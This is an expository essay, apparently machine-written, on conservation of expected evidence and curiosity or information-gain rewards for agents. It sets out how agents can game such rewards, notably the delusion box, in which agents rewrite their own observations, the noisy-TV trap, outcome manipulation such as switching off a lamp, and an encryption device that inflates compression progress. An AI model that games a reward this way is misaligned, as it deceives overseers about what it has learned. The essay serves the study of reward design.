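# Conservation of expected evidence and the gaming of self-measured loss reduction

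## What the theorem promises about a reward for learning

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory about agents that revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Under the theorem, the agent's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it might hold after its next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. So although the agent can expect to learn something, it cannot expect its confidence in the claim to rise or fall on average.

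Designers sometimes reward an artificial agent for learning, measured by the fall in its own uncertainty or the improvement in its own predictions, and let it work out where to look. The danger is that the agent can collect the reward by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. The theorem rules this out for an agent that updates exactly on evidence whose reliability it knows, because the gain it can expect equals the information that the evidence carries. This protection depends on several premises, and practical agents can violate any of them.

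### Beliefs, uncertainty and scores

Suppose an agent faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether a machine part has a crack. Its prior is the probability it gives to "yes" before it sees the evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. To compute the posterior by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each answer by the probability of seeing this evidence if that answer were true, then rescales the two products so that they add up to 1.

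Entropy measures how unsure a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p on "yes", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy peaks at 1 bit when the probability of a crack is 0.5, falls to 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.29 bits at 0.95, and reaches zero at certainty. Anyone can compute it from that probability without finding out whether the part has a crack.

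Calculating a loss requires the true answer. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the true answer. An agent that gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits if the answer is yes and 2.32 bits if it is no. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so the same forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

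Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by announcing the distribution she believes (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Some natural-looking payments fail this condition. Suppose a forecaster earns whatever probability she placed on the true answer, and she believes one of two possible answers has probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 earns her 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty earns her 0.70, so she does best to exaggerate.

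Log loss removes that temptation. An agent that believes p and reports r expects a log loss of H(p) plus a penalty for the difference between r and p, and the penalty is zero only when the two are the same. An honest agent therefore expects a log loss equal to the entropy of its belief. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that whoever pays b times the logarithmic score is buying information at a price of b per unit.

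Honest forecasters can still be wrong about the world, and calibration is the standard for judging this. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, 80% of the parts that it gives an 80% chance of having a crack do have one.

### The theorem and its proof

Write A for a claim and E for a possible piece of evidence. The proof takes two lines:

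P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not-E)

P(A) = P(A|E) P(E) + P(A|not-E) P(not-E)

The first line holds because A, if true, is true either with E or without it. The second line rewrites each term as a conditional probability times the probability of the condition. The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. An observation with more than two outcomes only adds terms. Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale, which means that nobody can use what the agent already knows to predict which way its belief will move on average.

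The identity is elementary and much older than its present name, which comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Yudkowsky illustrates it with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They treated an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her and took that as proof too. A judge who knows that either outcome will raise his suspicion should raise it before seeing the evidence.

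The theorem constrains the sizes of belief changes as well as their directions. Suppose an agent assigns a proposition a probability of 0.9 and uses a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. With probability 0.74 the test comes back positive and the belief rises to 0.973. With probability 0.26 it comes back negative and the belief drops to 0.692. The likely small rise balances the unlikely large fall, so the average is still 0.9. Yudkowsky's general point is that no plan of inquiry lets a true Bayesian expect to become more confident in a fixed proposition. The proposition has to be fixed because an agent that can change whether it is true is in a different position.

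### What an exact Bayesian can expect to gain

On average, the test leaves the agent's belief unchanged but reduces its uncertainty. If the agent starts at 0.5 and runs the same 80% test, its belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits in both cases, so the agent can foresee a gain of 0.278 bits without knowing which way its belief will move.

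In general, let Y be the answer to the question and X the observation. The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG = H(Y) − Σ P(x) H(Y|x) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(y|x) / P(y)]

The expression on the right is the mutual information between X and Y, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It is never negative because of conservation of expected evidence. Entropy plotted against probability is an arch, so the average of its heights at two points is lower than its height at the average of those points. The theorem makes the prior the weighted average of the posteriors, so the expected entropy after the observation can't exceed the entropy before it. If the observation is irrelevant, P(y|x) equals P(y) for every x, all the logarithms are zero, and an exact Bayesian expects no gain.

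Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, brought the measure into statistics from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He applied it to designing experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than reach a decision. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, trace information-gain exploration in machine learning back to Lindley. They list several agents built on it, including VIME and Plan2Explore, which seek experience from which they will learn most about the parameters of their own models of the environment.

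Expected gain is a forecast, and the actual gain from a single observation can be negative. The agent that started at 0.9 has an initial entropy of 0.469 bits. A positive result lowers the entropy to 0.179 bits, a gain of 0.290. A negative result raises it to 0.890 bits, a loss of 0.421, even though the agent has reasoned perfectly and learned something worth knowing. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results give an expected gain of 0.105 bits.

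Economists have turned the same mathematics into a test of whether a series of beliefs could be rational. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, stress that this holds whatever process generates the data, so a tester doesn't need to know what the right beliefs are. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. They found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify, which suggests that the forecasters did not meet the theorem's conditions.

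### An agent that misjudges its evidence

So far the agent has known how reliable its test is. In the next case, the test is right 60% of the time, but the agent believes it is right 95% of the time. It again starts from a probability of 0.5 and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

| | Right 80% of the time, and the agent knows it | Right 60% of the time, but the agent believes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the test | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.95 or 0.05 |
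| Entropy after the test | 0.722 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Gain as the agent measures it | 0.278 bits | 0.714 bits |
| True expected log loss after the test | 0.722 bits | 1.773 bits |
| True change in log loss | falls by 0.278 bits | rises by 0.773 bits |
| Information that the test carries | 0.278 bits | 0.029 bits |

The true loss in the right-hand column comes mostly from the 40% of cases in which the test is wrong. In those cases the agent has put only 0.05 on the truth and loses 4.32 bits. It loses only 0.07 bits in each of the other 60%, but its average loss is still higher than if it had ignored the test and stayed at 0.5. The Brier score shows the same pattern. The agent expects its score to improve from 0.25 to 0.0475, but the true average worsens to 0.3625.

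If this agent can choose between the two tests and is rewarded for the fall in its own entropy, it will pick the bad one, even with no intention to cheat. It ranks its options by the gain it expects, and overrating an option's reliability raises that option's rank.

Conservation of expected evidence does not reveal the fault at this point, because the belief goes to 0.95 or 0.05 equally often and so averages 0.5. The movement test does not reveal it either, since Augenblick and Rabin note that it cannot detect anything in a movement that starts from 0.5. The fault shows only at the next step. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.95 and it takes a second, independent test of the same kind. It expects the new result to agree with the old one about 90% of the time, but the two actually agree 52% of the time. Agreement raises the belief to 0.997 and disagreement returns it to 0.5, so on average it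 falls to about 0.76. The agent could not have predicted that fall, but an onlooker who knew the test's real reliability could have.

MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derives rules a learner can use to choose the most informative measurements. All of the rules assume that the learner's set of hypotheses is correct, and MacKay thought this assumption might prove to be their main weakness.

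### The gap between measured and true gain

The size of the error follows from a formula that Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use for every proper loss. Let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then the loss on a forecast p is

loss(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) H′(p)

where H is the entropy that belongs to that loss (p(1 − p) in the case of the Brier score) and H′ is its slope. For log loss this is easy to check. The loss takes only two values, −log₂ p and −log₂(1 − p), so a straight line in y passes through both. The height of the line at y = p is the agent's own expected loss, which is its entropy. The slope of the line is the difference between the two values, log₂[(1 − p)/p], and that is also the slope of the entropy curve at p.

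Call the belief before the observation p₀ and the belief after it p₁. The agent credits itself with H(p₀) − H(p₁). Its true reduction in loss is loss(y, p₀) − loss(y, p₁). Subtract the second from the first, and

measured gain − true gain = (y − p₁) H′(p₁) − (y − p₀) H′(p₀)

Averaged over many cases, each term on the right is a calibration error multiplied by a slope. If the agent is calibrated both before and after the observation, the average of y is p across all cases in which it holds a given belief p, so both terms are zero and the measured gain equals the true gain on average. In the example, the prior term is zero. When the agent says 0.95, the true frequency is 0.6 and the slope at 0.95 is −4.25, so the gap is (0.6 − 0.95) × (−4.25), or about 1.49 bits. This is the difference between the 0.714 bits the agent measured as a gain and the 0.773 bits it actually lost.

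Gollakota and colleagues point out that the slope of the entropy curve can hide a calibration error, because it is zero at p = 0.5. An agent that answers 0.5 to everything loses 1 bit each time, just as it predicts, even if the true answer is always yes. A correct estimate of one's own loss is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Calibration errors distort that estimate most at confident beliefs, where the curve is steep.

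Calibration also has to hold for the cases the agent actually meets. An agent may be calibrated over all machine parts and still be overconfident about old ones and underconfident about new ones, because the two errors cancel. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if someone can predict an agent's losses better than the agent's own entropy does, they have found a group of cases on which the agent is miscalibrated. In their experiments on credit and marketing data, separately trained loss predictors beat the self-estimate by more when the original predictor was worse calibrated. If an agent chooses its own questions and favours the kind of case on which it is overconfident, the errors no longer cancel and the gap opens again.

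Researchers can measure the same kind of gap in language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own output with their log loss on human text. Training the models to follow instructions lowered the entropy and raised the log loss, a gap in the same direction as in the 60% test.

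### Paying for certainty and paying for scores

A designer can reward learning in two ways. One is to reward the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which requires only those beliefs. The other is to ask for a forecast before and after the observation and reward the improvement in its score. This requires a reference answer, which is a correct answer held by whoever runs the training.

For a calibrated agent, the entropy payment and the log-score payment have the same expected value. With the 80% test, the entropy payment is 0.278 bits every time. The log-score payment is 0.678 bits when the test is right and minus 1.322 bits when it is wrong, which averages 0.278. The agreement extends beyond this example. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that seeking the most expected information is a special case of seeking the most expected utility. A recent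 essay with the same title works through the argument for a scientist who must report a distribution over some unknown quantity. If her payment must be strictly proper, depend only on the probability she gave to the true value, and vary smoothly, then it must have the form A log q + B, where q is that probability, A is a constant and B may depend on the true value but not on her report. Her expected improvement from an experiment is then A times the expected information gain. The B terms cancel because, by conservation of expected evidence, her expectation of B before the experiment equals the average of her expectations after it.

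The two rewards diverge when the agent is miscalibrated. The agent with the 60% test gains 0.714 bits under the entropy reward but loses 0.773 bits under the log score. If the designer reads the agent's beliefs off its reports, a reward for low entropy is not a proper scoring rule, because the agent does best by reporting certainty whatever the evidence. Under the log score, certainty in a false answer gets the worst possible score. An entropy reward is safe only when something else keeps the agent calibrated, but its advantage is that it can be used where nobody has the answers.

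Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, use a cruder reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Their agents choose sensors for tracking people in a shopping mall or decide which part of an image to examine, and labelled data supplies the truth during training. After a constant shift, this reward differs from negative entropy by at most log(e + n − 1) − 1 for a question with n possible answers, or about 0.45 bits when n is 2. The approximation loses detail, since a correct guess gets the same reward at 60% confidence as at 95%, but misplaced confidence adds nothing to the reward. The agent with the 60% test would improve from 50% to 60% correct guesses, so its average reward would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

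### Real information and useful information

Even when everything works, the theorem guarantees only information about the chosen question, whether or not that question matters. A bit about the result of an inconsequential coin toss counts as much as a bit about whether a bridge will hold.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with coherent preferences never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's work of 1954. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each possible result, while an agent that does not look must choose one act for all of them, so looking cannot lower the expected payoff. It raises the expected payoff unless the same act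 is best whatever the result, in which case the evidence has no value for the decision, however informative it is. A reward measured in bits can therefore lead a perfectly calibrated agent to seek answers that affect no decision, so whoever sets the questions has to make sure they are relevant.

### The premises

The guarantee requires exact updating, which means both applying Bayes' rule correctly and putting the right probabilities into it. The agent with the 60% test got the arithmetic right but the test's reliability wrong. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result from propositions learned for certain to uncertain evidence, provided that the agent follows the matching update rule. But exact inference often requires too much computation, and Satsangi and colleagues list the approximations that designers use instead. Whether a trained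 system comes close enough to exact updating is an empirical question. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines it for language-model agents by testing their beliefs against the martingale property.

The evidence must also come from outside the agent. Suppose an agent has used the 80% test, reached 0.8, and written down "probably yes". It later reads its own note and treats it as the result of a second, independent test. Its belief rises to 0.94, and it measures a gain of 0.40 bits. But the note contains no new information, and the true expected log loss rises from 0.72 bits to 0.89.

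The agent must use all of its evidence, including how it got that evidence. MacKay asked whether the choice of what to measure could push a learner's conclusions away from the truth. It can't, as long as the learner's choices depend only on things it has already taken into account and it keeps every result. But an agent that repeats the 80% test until it gets a "yes", and remembers only that result, ends at 0.8 every time. Its average belief has moved from 0.5 to 0.8, which violates conservation of expected evidence, and it measures a gain of 0.278 bits each time. Because a "yes" was bound to come eventually, getting one carries no information, and the true expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.32.

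The agent must not be able to influence the true answer. An agent that gives even odds on whether a lamp will be on at noon can remove its uncertainty by switching the lamp off. It is then certain and correct, so there is no calibration gap, and a log score computed from the reference answer shows a full bit of improvement. Scoring predictions can expose false confidence, but it cannot expose an agent that makes its predictions come true. The same problem is harder to notice when the question is what a person thinks and the agent can influence that person by asking.

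Finally, the reward must be negative when entropy rises as well as positive when it falls. The rewards from a sequence of observations then add up to the first entropy minus the last, so their total cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. This limit no longer holds if a designer clips negative rewards to zero. The agent that started at 0.9 with the 80% test would then receive 0.290 bits for a positive result and zero for a negative one. That averages 0.214 bits per test, about twice the 0.105 bits of information that the test provides.

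## The delusion box, for an agent that can rewrite its own observations

An agent that controls its own sensors can make its observations as predictable as it likes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what four idealised agents would do with this power. They argue that the agent seeking correct predictions would blind itself, while the one seeking knowledge would keep observing the world.

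### The box and the four agents

All four agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility across the futures that the remaining programs predict. No real computer could do this, but the idealisation removes calculation errors, so the agents differ only in what they value and when.

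The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program d. If the world produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o). The initial program returns every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that returns the same observation whatever the world produces. The box represents any way a real agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

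| Agent | Utility after a history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
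| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs consistent with h | Only the step that lies m steps ahead |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see everything else.

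The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it can have the box play the shortest sequence that counts as success. Suppose the fake takes 3 steps, the real goal takes 10, and the box exists with probability P. The fake is then worth P/2³ and the real goal at most 1/2¹⁰, so the fake is the better choice whenever P is above 1/128, which is less than 1%. But this agent has to replace its real observations with fake ones, so it can no longer observe the world.

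The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of the four to an agent rewarded for low prediction loss. It makes many errors while learning about a complicated world, roughly in proportion to minus the logarithm of the true program's prior probability. It makes fewer errors learning that the world contains a delusion box, because many programs share that feature and their combined probability is higher. Once the agent believes the box exists, it stops making errors by having the box output a predictable sequence, much as the other agent makes its predictions come true by switching off the lamp.

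The knowledge-seeking agent favors a history with a low prior probability, because such a history rules out many programs. Suppose eight equally likely programs remain. If four predict one observation and four predict another, either result halves ρ(h) and supplies one bit. If the agent has the box output a constant zero, all eight programs predict the zero and none is ruled out. Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would be introducing.

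Ring and Orseau compare how far ρ(h) can fall in two cases. If the agent only ever feeds itself data it has made, every world with a delusion box remains possible, so ρ(h) cannot fall below their combined probability. The true program is one of those worlds and has a lower probability, so the agent can lower ρ(h) further by observing the world. The same conclusion follows more simply if d is a deterministic program that the agent knows, because d(o) then depends only on o and cannot reveal more about the world than o would. The agent may still try the box to learn how it works, which is why Ring and Orseau conclude only that the knowledge-seeker will not use it consistently.

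Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that the arguments are formally presented but incomplete. The argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only an optimal agent that already knows which environment it is in. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to converge on the same behaviour. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, supported this by proving that the learning agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run for a certain class of horizons. The proof applies only to deterministic worlds, where the same actions always bring the same observations.

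### Unlikely observations and informative ones

In a deterministic world, an agent is uncertain about its next observation only because it does not know which world it is in. It therefore learns something from every surprise, and rewarding it for unlikely observations rewards learning. If the world has real randomness, the agent can observe something unlikely and learn nothing from it. Orseau acknowledged in the Muehlhauser interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

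The same weakness makes the delusion box a problem again. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) points out that the knowledge-seeker's reason to avoid the box depends on what programs the box can run. If they can't generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the world is hard to predict, the agent may prefer the world. But if the box has a source of randomness and can show any of 16 patterns with equal probability, each pattern is as unlikely as a real observation that carries four bits of information, and the box can keep producing them indefinitely.

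An agent that considers only deterministic programs can't recognise its mistake, because none of those programs describes a source of noise. Each random pattern eliminates fifteen-sixteenths of the remaining programs, so by its own measure the agent is learning fast. MacKay saw this danger in assuming that the learner's set of hypotheses is correct.

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) changed the design by allowing hypotheses that assign probabilities to observations and by rewarding the agent for information about which hypothesis is true. The agent's utility is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs about the environment. They call it KL-KSA, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another.

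The difference between the two rewards appears when the uncertainty of the next observation is split into its sources. Let ν stand for a hypothesis, w(ν) for the agent's probability that it is true, and ξ for the agent's overall forecast, which is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by w(ν). Then

H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

The first sum is the expected information gain, which is positive only where the hypotheses assign different probabilities to what will happen next. The second sum is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis. An agent that seeks high entropy in its observations maximizes the total of both sums, while KL-KSA maximizes only the first.

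Suppose an agent can look around a corner, where it thinks a wall and an open passage are equally likely, or watch a screen that it knows displays one of 16 patterns, each equally likely. The view around the corner has one bit of entropy, all of which is information. The screen has four bits of entropy, but every hypothesis gives each pattern a probability of 1/16, so seeing a pattern doesn't change the credibility of any hypothesis. The entropy-seeker watches the screen, and KL-KSA looks around the corner. If KL-KSA did not know the odds of the patterns, it would have some reason to watch the screen, but less and less as it learned them.

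For the same reason, KL-KSA gets no reward from a random program in the delusion box. Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids traps it could never escape, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. A reward for accurate prediction can instead lead an agent into a trap, because the agent predicts perfectly when every action leads to the same observation.

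KL-KSA still depends on exact updating. The true environment must be among its hypotheses, and the agent must remember which program it has sent to the box, or it would treat its own fabricated observations as new information.

Hibbard preferred to change what the utility function refers to. In *Model-based Utility Functions* he proposed that an agent should first learn a model of the world and then value states of the world as the model represents them. In one of his examples, three variables move through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent sees only two of them and scores a point when its action matches the third. It can infer the third variable 99% of the time by watching the other two. If it replaces its observations, it has to guess and is right only half the time, so it does not use the delusion box.

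But the agent still calculates its expected score from its own model. In this example, the calculated utility equals the agent's confidence in its best guess, so an overconfident model would make that utility too high. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

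### A test in a small maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, implemented these agents in AIXIjs, which runs in a web browser. The agents move around a maze on a 10 × 10 grid and sense only which neighbouring tiles are walls and what reward they receive. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward 75% of the time when the agent stands on it. The knowledge-seekers do not try to maximise reward, but its randomness affects what they observe.

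The software includes two entropy-seeking agents. Let ξ(e) be the probability that the agent gave to what it observed. The "Square" agent has utility −ξ(e), whose expected value is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and the "Shannon" agent has utility −log ξ(e), whose expected value is the Shannon entropy. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested them against KL-KSA by placing a tile that emits random observations from a large set next to the starting position. Both entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored as usual.

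Aslanides built that maze as a trap. In an ordinary maze, where the dispenser was the only source of randomness, the gap depended on how much the agents had to learn. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps.

| Agent | Knows the map, but not where the dispenser is | Must learn about every tile separately |
|---|---|---|
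| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When the agents knew the map, they only had to learn where the dispenser was. After finding it, KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, while the entropy-seekers stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were the only thing in the maze that remained unpredictable. KL-KSA's lower score in this condition does not reflect a failure to learn, since the unvisited tiles held no more information. When the agents had to learn about each tile separately, KL-KSA had a reason to visit them all and clearly outperformed the others.

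Such exact calculations don't scale. KL-KSA's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible maps, too many to store in memory. Aslanides and colleagues avoided this by treating each tile as independent. That shortcut suits a grid but not a stream of camera images.

### Learning progress in place of a posterior

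Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, call the detuned television the "noisy TV" problem. Many of their exploration methods add a reward for curiosity, often the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation. Because noise always produces errors, an agent with this reward can get stuck in front of it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) propose rewarding improvement in prediction instead, a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. This is close to the older idea of compression progress.

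The method uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the agent updates it at regular intervals. An error model estimates how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made, on average, in the same situation. Both work with the logarithm of the mean squared error, and

reward = expected log error of the previous version − actual log error of the current version

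If the latest update halved the squared error in some part of a maze, the agent earns a reward of about 0.69 there (the natural logarithm of 2). In front of a noisy screen, the agent predicts equally badly before and after the update, so its reward averages zero. The agent compares its predictions with what it then observes and never calculates a probability distribution over possible worlds, so false confidence alone earns it nothing.

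Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant, provided that the probability of the data depends on the model's parameters only through the squared error, and in a particular logarithmic form. The reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, with one further condition, only then. The theorem sets only a minimum, so the reward could be much larger than the information gain, although Hou and colleagues describe the two as rising and falling together. For an exact Bayesian, the expected gain and the information are equal. The theorem also averages the earlier error over all the parameter settings that the agent considered possible, while the algorithm has one earlier network and averages its errors over recent observations. Hou and colleagues say that it is hard to know how far the theorem holds without its assumptions, and they rely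 on experiments to support the method.

The simplest experiment used images of handwritten digits. One image always led to itself, and another led to a random digit. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Under AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise, this took about 400 steps, and the rewards were higher for the random images for a while. Under EDT, which rewards observations that differ from those already seen, the rewards for the random images stayed higher throughout.

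Hou and colleagues next used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states. They ran it without noise, with a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, and with a noisy action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph if it stood still. The last version is close to the random program in Hibbard's caveat, because the agent could replace its observations with noise at any time. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most states with the flickering wall (1,434) and with the noisy action (1,340). EDT was narrowly ahead in the maze without noise.

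The new method's drawback was clearer in MountainCar, a task in which an agent controls a car in a valley. Without noise, the new method covered 76.5% of the possible states, while an ensemble method, which rewards disagreement among several models, covered 91.2%. When the agent could trigger random observations, the new method covered 67.0% and the ensemble method 61.0%. That lead is weak evidence, because there were only five runs and the new method's standard deviation was 14.6 points. The large drops in some other methods' coverage are stronger evidence. One fell from 90.9% to 12.8%.

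Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of six comparisons across three Atari games, each played with and without a noisy action. In Space Invaders, noise reduced its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had scored highest without noise fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that most curiosity methods score nothing, Learning Progress Monitoring made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, and its rivals needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores.

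## Compression progress and an agent that makes its own secrets

Learning Progress Monitoring rewards an agent for improving its recent predictions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a broader reward, for improving the agent's account of everything it has ever observed. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he expected this single drive to lead to science, art, music and jokes. Yudkowsky objected that this drive would lead an agent to build machines that hide trivial data and then reveal it.

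### Paying for a shorter history

Compressing data means using patterns in it to store it in fewer bits. A program that assigns probability q to an event can encode it in about −log₂ q bits, which is the program's log loss on that event. The compressed length of a history is therefore roughly the program's total log loss plus the length of the program itself.

Schmidhuber's agent keeps a complete history h of its observations, actions and rewards. A compressor, such as a neural network that learns to predict, keeps searching for a shorter way to encode h. A controller chooses the agent's actions and learns by trial and error to maximise

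reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs for the history. The old and new compressors must both work on the same history. Otherwise the agent could earn a reward just by moving on to easier data.

This agent soon gets bored in a dark room because nothing is left to compress, and a screen of white noise bores it because it can't compress the noise. It earns reward by learning patterns it doesn't yet know. Newton's law of gravity is a short program that compresses many observations of falling objects, so finding it would earn a large reward. Schmidhuber explains taste in music the same way. A listener gains little from a song she has just heard ten times, or from one too strange for her to find any pattern in. She gains the most from a song whose new patterns she can pick up quickly.

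The proposal assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help predict the future. Schmidhuber also expected most agents to have external goals, with the curiosity reward added to the reward for achieving them.

### The encrypted stream

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit on 3 October 2009. The New Atlantis (2009), covering the talk live, reported him as saying that the change in the number of bits needed matters, not the number itself. Yudkowsky writes in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber offered this as the best and most moral goal for an AI. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the agent could maximise it better by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s with a randomly generated key and later reveals the key. In a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he said that once the device reveals the key, a long,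 random-looking stream decrypts to a row of 1s.

Suppose the key has 128 bits and the stream is a million 1s. The cipher stretches the key into a million random-looking bits, which determine which 1s get flipped. A compressor that cannot break the cipher finds no pattern in the result, so it needs a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the compressor needs another 128 bits to store that key, but it can then replace the stored stream with an instruction to encrypt a million 1s with it. If the program for the cipher takes 5,000 bits, this saves about 995,000 bits. The compressor can reuse the program for the next device, where it saves almost the full million.

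An exact Bayesian who knows how the device works is uncertain only about the key. Each of the 2¹²⁸ equally likely keys produces one particular stream, so the key and the stream together carry 128 bits of information. If the device reveals the key first, the Bayesian gains all 128 bits and can predict the whole stream. If the stream comes first, each new bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 148 bits, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million. The Bayesian then predicts the other 999,852 bits and learns almost nothing when the device reveals the key.

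### Inflated bits and worthless bits

Because its computing power is limited, the compressor measures a gain of nearly a million bits from at most 128 bits of information. Its predictions of the stream really do improve, whereas the agent that trusted a 60% test too much credited itself with a gain while its predictions got worse. Before the compressor had the key, it gave each bit a probability of 0.5 and had a loss of one bit each time, as it expected. A designer who scored it against the true stream would find the same gain, so neither a calibration test nor a reference answer reveals the problem. The agent here knew how the device worked but could not calculate what that implied about the stream, so its updating was not exact.

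Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this dependence on computing power into their definition of information. Someone without the key who can run only reasonably fast programs can't distinguish a strong generator's output from random bits. They therefore separate what an observer with limited computing power can't predict from the structure it can learn. They call this structure epiplexity and measure it by the size of the best model the observer can use. The encrypted stream has very little epiplexity, since even with the key, the model consists only of the key, the cipher and the instruction to write 1s. A reward for epiplexity would therefore be far less than a million bits for Yudkowsky's device. However, Finzi and colleagues propose the measure for choosing training data, not for rewarding agents, and they note that it doesn't show whether the structure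 is useful for a particular task.

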